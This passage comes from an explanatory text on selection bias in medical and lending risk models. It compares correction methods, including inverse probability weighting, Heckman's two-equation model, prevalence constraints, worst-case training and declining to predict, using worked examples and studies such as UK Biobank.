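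A more reliable test used only the loans with known outcomes. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that matched a Γ of 3, and repeated this 20 times with three models. When Γ was assumed to be 1, the method picked a winner in all 120 comparisons, and 16 of those winners were wrong. With the correct Γ of 3, it ranked 37 of the 60 pairs of models correctly for the worst 5% of predictions and left the other 23 undecided. For the worst 10%, it left all 60 undecided. These comparisons used the estimated ranges without widening them for sampling error.

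If the range is too wide for a decision, a lender may be able to find out some of the hidden outcomes. Mansouri's method selects the cases that would narrow the range most for a given cost. In the LendingClub experiment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty for a fixed model and a fixed definition of a large loss. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%. Choosing the cases with predictions closest to 50% removed almost none, because such a prediction has nearly the same Brier score whichever outcome occurs.

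For the same reason, a low and certain tail loss doesn't make a model good. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 in every case, so the score for the worst 5% is certain to be 0.25 too. The trained models in the experiment scored about 0.85 to 0.87 on their worst 5%, but their overall average was about 0.135, which is better than 0.25.

The advantage of targeted checks also depends on choosing a suitable Γ, because the method still applies the original limit to every case that stays hidden. Random checks narrow the range more slowly, but they can show whether the hidden cases are within that limit.

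## Correcting a model for selection

Checking a random sample of hidden cases is the most direct remedy for missing outcomes, but developers often have to work with the existing file. Several methods try to correct a model trained on such a file, and each relies on outside information or an assumption to make up for what the file lacks.

### Inverse probability weighting

The most common method, inverse probability weighting, weights each selected case by one divided by its chance of selection. If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of entering the file, it contains about 100 of them. Counting each as 10 people makes up for the 900 or so who are missing.

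To put this more generally, let π be a person's chance of selection, given the characteristics that affected it. Let *L* be anything we want to average over the target population, such as the penalty for a model's prediction. Then

average over everyone of (S × *L* / π) = average over everyone of *L*

In a group of people with the same π and the same *L*, a share π are in the file and each contributes *L*/π, so the group's average is π × *L*/π, or *L*. People outside the file have S = 0 and contribute nothing, so the file supplies everything on the left side except the population size. To train a model for the target population, a developer multiplies each record's penalty by 1/π and minimizes the total.

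This works under three conditions:

- The developer has measured the causes of selection, so that among people who share them, selection is unrelated to the other inputs and the outcome.
- The developer has modelled their effect correctly, so the estimated chances of selection are right.
- Positivity holds. If some kind of person had no chance of selection, nobody in the file can stand in for them.

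In the earlier example of groups A and B, group A had 1,000 people and a true risk of 10%. The file included 90% of the group's sick members and 10% of its well members, which came to 90 people each. The table shows how many people the 90 sick and the 90 well represent under different weights.

| Weights | Sick people represented | Well people represented | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 50% |
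| Based on group only (1/0.18 for everyone) | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| True selection chances (1/0.9 and 1/0.1) | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The group-only weights restore group A to its proper size but leave the risk just as wrong. If the model is flexible and the weights depend only on its inputs, weighting hardly changes the predictions, because everyone with the same inputs gets the same weight. Such weights can still help a model that is too simple to fit the true pattern, by making it fit best where most of the target population is. To correct the risk, the weights have to use something that affected selection and isn't among the model's inputs.

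Weights can also serve other purposes. Amsterdam used them to balance nationality groups within the file of past investigations, without estimating anyone's chance of having been investigated.

### Unstable weights

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few records can represent many people. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 180 people from group A, that is 1,000² / 9,111, or about 110.

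If the file had included only 1% of the well people in group A, it would have about 9 of them, each with a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would be 11. By chance, the file could easily contain 6 or 12 instead, which would change the estimated risk to 14% or 8%.

Developers often limit extreme weights to avoid this. In *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023) replaced the highest and lowest 2.5% of weights with less extreme values. This makes the estimates steadier but brings back some of the original error. If the weights of the 9 well people were capped at 50, the estimated risk would be 18%.

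### Building weights for volunteers

Nobody knows the chance that a particular person will volunteer for a study, so researchers estimate it by comparing volunteers with a census or a representative survey. For example, if people who rent their homes and are in poor health make up 2% of the volunteers but 6% of the census, each volunteer in that group gets a weight of 3.

With many characteristics, most combinations are too rare to count this way, so researchers train a model to predict whether a record comes from the volunteers or the census. Van Alten and colleagues did this for UK Biobank, using a 5% sample of the 2011 census restricted to the ages and areas that UK Biobank had invited. They could use only characteristics recorded in both sources: birth year, sex, ethnicity, education, employment, region, housing, number of cars, self-reported health and whether the person lived alone.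 These characteristics and their combinations gave 4,820 possible predictors, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the useful ones.

Kundu and colleagues describe two methods for when only summary statistics are available. If a census publishes the share of people with each combination of characteristics, researchers can divide shares as in the example above. If it publishes only separate totals, such as the number of women and the number of smokers, researchers can choose a selection model whose weights reproduce those totals. The first method usually requires broad categories, and in one of Kundu and colleagues' simulations, weights based on such categories doubled an estimate's squared error compared with no weighting. The second depends on choosing the right form for the selection model.

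The UK Biobank weights removed an average of 87% of the error in associations between yes/no characteristics. That figure overstates how well the weights would work for other questions, because the same characteristics were used to build them. When van Alten and colleagues rebuilt the weights for each association without its two characteristics, the average fell to 69%.

On average, the weighted data were about as precise as a representative sample of 157,000 people, or 32% of the original number. This figure reflects the loss of precision but doesn't account for any remaining bias. Weighting raised the share of participants in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, still below the census figure of 9.3%. By the earlier calculation from squared error, weighting made the participants as informative on this question as roughly 1,300 randomly chosen people, up from 35.

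Weights like these can't correct for influences on volunteering that the census didn't record, such as personality. They also can't make UK Biobank represent places where it invited nobody. And a census rarely records the disease that a model is meant to predict. If sick people are more or less likely to volunteer than well people with the same census characteristics, the weights won't correct for that difference.

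A hospital may have better information, because its records include patients who did not join its research collection. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* describes weights built from such records for a collection at UCLA. Predicting participation from the records gave an AUROC of 0.85, and patients who received primary care at UCLA were much more likely to take part. With the weights, researchers reproduced 54% more of the genetic associations from earlier studies. However, the weights make participants resemble UCLA's patients, who are themselves a selected group.

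### Can selection on a collider be repaired?

Researchers disagree about whether weighting can fix the most direct form of collider bias, in which both the exposure and the outcome affect who is in the data. Weiskopf and colleagues say this form "cannot be fixed with post hoc adjustment" and is a fatal error when built into a study's design. They accept that later analysis can reduce some other kinds of collider bias.

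The version of the gout example given earlier shows that selection can be corrected with enough information. The rheumatology clinic saw everyone with gout or rheumatoid arthritis and 931 of the 9,504 patients with neither. If the students knew those rates, they could give each of the 931 a weight of 10.2, and the risk ratio would return from 0.11 to 1.0.

Kundu and colleagues tested this kind of repair on real records from the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which recruits mainly surgical patients. In the full collection, women's odds of having had cancer were 0.95 times men's. The researchers then drew a sample using a rule that depended on both cancer and sex, which made the ratio appear to be 1.22. Three weighting methods that used the rule's variables all brought it back to 0.95. In *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*, Breen and Ermisch (2021) also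 derive situations in which weighting removes or reduces the bias from selecting on a collider that comes after the outcome.

Weiskopf and colleagues are right about ordinary adjustment, which compares people who share some third characteristic. When the two diseases bring people to the clinic, there may be no third characteristic that would remove the bias. The clinic's charts also don't show how many people with neither disease stayed away. If everyone the clinic saw had at least one of the diseases, positivity would fail and no weights could correct the bias. The bias can therefore be corrected in principle, but only with information that a clinic's own records usually lack.

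Kundu and colleagues also tried to correct the full Michigan collection, whose true selection rule nobody knows. About 49% of its participants had had cancer, compared with 10% in a national health survey. In national cancer registry data, women's lifetime odds of cancer were 0.79 to 0.93 times men's, depending on the years covered.

| Weights | Women's odds of cancer relative to men's |
|---|---|
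| None | 0.95 |
| Age, race, smoking, weight, diabetes and heart disease | 1.08 to 1.25 |
| The same, plus cancer | 0.88 to 0.90 |

The weights that left out cancer made the estimate worse than no weighting. To include cancer, the researchers needed outside figures on how common it was among people with similar characteristics.

Weighting can make estimates less accurate if the selection model has the wrong form, even when it includes the right variables. In one set of simulations, two variables affected selection more strongly in combination than the fitted model allowed. For one coefficient, all four weighting methods then had at least six times the squared error of the unweighted estimate. Weighting usually still helped when selection distorted the unweighted estimates more severely.

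### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published a correction in 1979 that allows unrecorded factors to affect both selection and the outcome, as long as they follow a particular statistical pattern. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, set out its two equations. In simplified notation, they are:

a person is selected if *a* + *u* > 0

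outcome = *b* + *z*

Here *a* and *b* depend on the recorded inputs, while *u* and *z* stand for everything else. The method assumes that *u* and *z* follow bell curves and may be correlated. Someone whose inputs make selection unlikely (a low *a*) needs a high *u* to be selected. If *u* and *z* are positively correlated, the selected people will also tend to have a high *z*, so

average outcome among selected people = *b* + *k* × λ

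The factor λ is the height of the standard bell curve at *a* divided by the chance of selection. It is about 0.2 when that chance is 90%, 0.8 when it is 50% and 1.75 when it is 10%. The number *k* is the correlation between *u* and *z* times the standard deviation of *z*. A researcher first uses everyone's inputs to estimate each person's chance of selection, then fits the outcome among selected people with λ as an extra input, whose coefficient estimates *k*.

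The method works best with a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Suppose doctors measure the blood pressure of half the people who live near a clinic and a tenth of those who live far away. The readings average 131.4 for the nearby group and 139 for the distant one. If distance has no effect on blood pressure, and everyone's other inputs are the same, the difference of 7.6 must equal *k* × (1.75 − 0.8). So *k* is 8, and the true average is 131.4 − 8 × 0.8, or 125.

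This answer is sensitive to its assumptions. If living far away raised blood pressure by 3 points, the distant readings would average 142, and the same calculation would give 122.5 for everyone, when the true averages were 125 for people nearby and 128 for people far away. The estimate also depends on the assumed bell curves. If the unrecorded influences on selection were spread evenly over a range instead, it would be about 122.

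Without such a variable, λ depends on the same inputs as the outcome and often changes almost linearly with *a*. The data then do little to separate selection from the inputs' own effects, and the answer depends mainly on the assumed curves. Balachandar and colleagues add that models of this kind are harder to fit when the outcome is yes or no, as it is in most risk prediction.

### Using known prevalence and doctors' expertise

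Balachandar and colleagues extend Heckman's approach by adding facts about the disease and how doctors test for it. These can include the disease's overall prevalence, which public health agencies often estimate, but prevalence alone may not be enough. In the A/B example, the true risks are 10% for group A and 20% for group B, an average of 15%, while the rates in the file are 50% and 20%. Dividing everyone's odds by the same number until the average reached 15% would give about 23% for group A and 7% for group B, so group A would still wrongly appear to have the higher risk.

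Their model therefore also describes who gets tested. It gives each person a risk score that combines recorded features with one unrecorded quantity, which could reflect something the doctor noticed. People with higher risk scores are more likely to be tested, but recorded features can also affect testing directly, as when a screening program invites people over a certain age. Their "expertise constraint" assumes that some features affect testing only through risk. Under this assumption, for example, a tall woman is no more likely to be tested for cancer than a short woman at the same risk.

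They applied the model to 54,746 women in UK Biobank aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram in the next ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. They set the overall rate at 2%, based on published national figures, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women.

The researchers checked the model in four ways:

- **Later diagnoses.** Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. Some untested women attended a later follow-up visit, where the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, similar to published results for established breast cancer risk models.
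- **Family history.** The researchers had withheld this information from the model. Of the fifth of women with the highest estimated unrecorded risk, 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, compared with 7.5% of the lowest fifth.
- **Known risk factors.** Predicted risk rose with genetic risk, age, a previous biopsy and an early first period.
- **Screening policy.** The UK invites women for screening from age 50. The model found that women who would reach that age during the study were more likely to be tested than their risk alone would explain.

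Without the known prevalence, the model learned that risk rose with age and then fell, contrary to other evidence. Few women under 50 have mammograms, and those who do tend to be at unusually high risk, which made the risk for their age group look higher than it was.

The follow-up results are the most direct evidence about untested women, but they show only that the model can rank these women, not that 1% was the right rate. The women who returned may also differ from those who didn't. The 2% figure may be wrong for UK Biobank, because its volunteers are not typical of the country.

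### Training for the worst case

A developer who can't estimate the effect of unrecorded selection may still be willing to limit it. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, assume that

1/Γ ≤ P(S=1 | *x*, *y*) / P(S=1 | *x*) ≤ Γ

The fraction in the middle is the distortion in the earlier selection identity. (This Γ limits selection chances, while the one in the section on sensitivity analysis limited the odds of the outcome.) Recorded inputs can affect selection to any degree, as long as some people of every kind remain in the file. The method trains a model to minimize its penalty in the worst population the limit allows. In effect, it multiplies the weight of the worst-predicted outcomes at each input by Γ and divides the weight of the others by Γ.

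Suppose the file shows a 10% risk for people with certain inputs, and Γ is 2. The true risk could then be anywhere from 5% to 20%. If the penalty is the Brier score or cross-entropy, the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected penalty is 20%, the possible risk closest to 50%. This protects against a large underestimate, but if the true risk is 10%, the model predicts twice that.

A larger Γ allows for stronger selection but makes predictions less accurate. With a Γ of 5, the best worst-case prediction is 50% for every group whose risk in the file is between 10% and 90%. The A/B example needs a Γ of 5, because the file includes 90% of the sick in group A but only 18% of the group as a whole. The method would therefore stop ranking the two groups in the wrong order, but only by predicting 50% for both.

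Sahoo and colleagues argue for limiting only the unrecorded part of selection, because a flexible model can already adapt to the recorded part. In one of their examples, an outcome is 10 or −10 in one group and 4 or −4 in another, and is positive two-thirds of the time in both. Ordinary training predicts about 3.3 for the first group and 1.3 for the second. As Γ grows, their method shrinks both predictions towards zero. A version that limits all selection together shrinks only the first group's prediction, which falls below the second group's for some values of Γ.

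They tested the method on hospital records with simulated selection and on mental health surveys. In the survey experiment, they trained models on the Household Pulse survey and tested them on a telephone survey with a higher response rate. In both experiments, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the training population and on the target population than methods that limit all selection together.

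### Declining to predict

A model can refer patients unlike those in its training data to a clinician instead of correcting its predictions for them. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare* that the usual corrections can reduce accuracy by forcing two different populations to look alike. Their T-Net trains one neural network to predict the outcome, using patients whose outcomes are known, and another to predict whether a patient belongs to that selected group, using all patients. It predicts risk only for patients the second network identifies as similar to the selected group, and refers the rest to clinicians. A second version, MT-Net, shares part of one network between the two tasks, which helped when data were scarce.

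Chauhan and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data and two real datasets, one on diabetes with 70,692 people and one on COVID-19 with 20,352. They simulated the selection by leaving out 5% to 40% of patients, so they knew everyone's outcome. Their benchmark was an ordinary model scored only on patients in the selected group. An ordinary model scored on everyone had an average AUROC about 7% below the benchmark on the artificial data and 2% to 3% below it on the real datasets. T-Net's AUROC, averaged over different dataset sizes, was within 0.002 of the benchmark on the COVID-19 data and 0.005 on the diabetes data.

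This comparison favours T-Net because the researchers scored it only on the patients it accepted, but scored the competing corrections on everyone. Some of those corrections did worse than no correction, so Chauhan and colleagues recommend always training an uncorrected model for comparison. Three of the better corrections had lower average AUROCs for patients left out of training than for selected patients, by 5 to 8 points on the COVID-19 data and 15 to 33 points on the diabetes data. These gaps support caution with patients like those left out, but they don't show that referring them leads to better care.

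The method assumes that selection depends only on recorded inputs. If group membership is the only input in the A/B example, the system can't distinguish the 180 group A members in the file from the 820 who aren't. It must either predict 50% for all 1,000 or refer them all.

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the patients who get no prediction may come from disadvantaged groups, which could worsen inequalities. They argue that referral is better than a harmful prediction, and that withholding the model from everyone would also hurt patients it could help. But referral helps only if a clinician has time to see the patient. It may also return patients to the doctors who rarely tested people like them.

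### Comparing the methods

All of these methods need something that the outcomes in the file can't supply.

| Method | What the developer must know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Each selected person's chance of selection, including any effect of the outcome | Missing causes or a wrong selection model can make estimates worse; very small chances make them unstable |
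| Participation weights | Characteristics recorded in both the file and a representative source | Other influences on volunteering remain |
| Heckman's correction | Everyone's inputs, and ideally a variable that affects selection but not the outcome | The variable affects the outcome after all, or the unrecorded factors don't follow the assumed curves |
| Known prevalence and expertise | The outcome's rate in the whole population, and features that affect testing only through risk | The rate comes from a different population, or doctors respond to those features for other reasons |
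| Worst-case training | A limit on the effect of unrecorded selection | A low limit gives too little protection, and a high one pushes predictions towards 50% |
| Declining to predict | Inputs for both selected and unselected people | People with the same inputs can have different risks inside and outside the file; referred patients may get no help |
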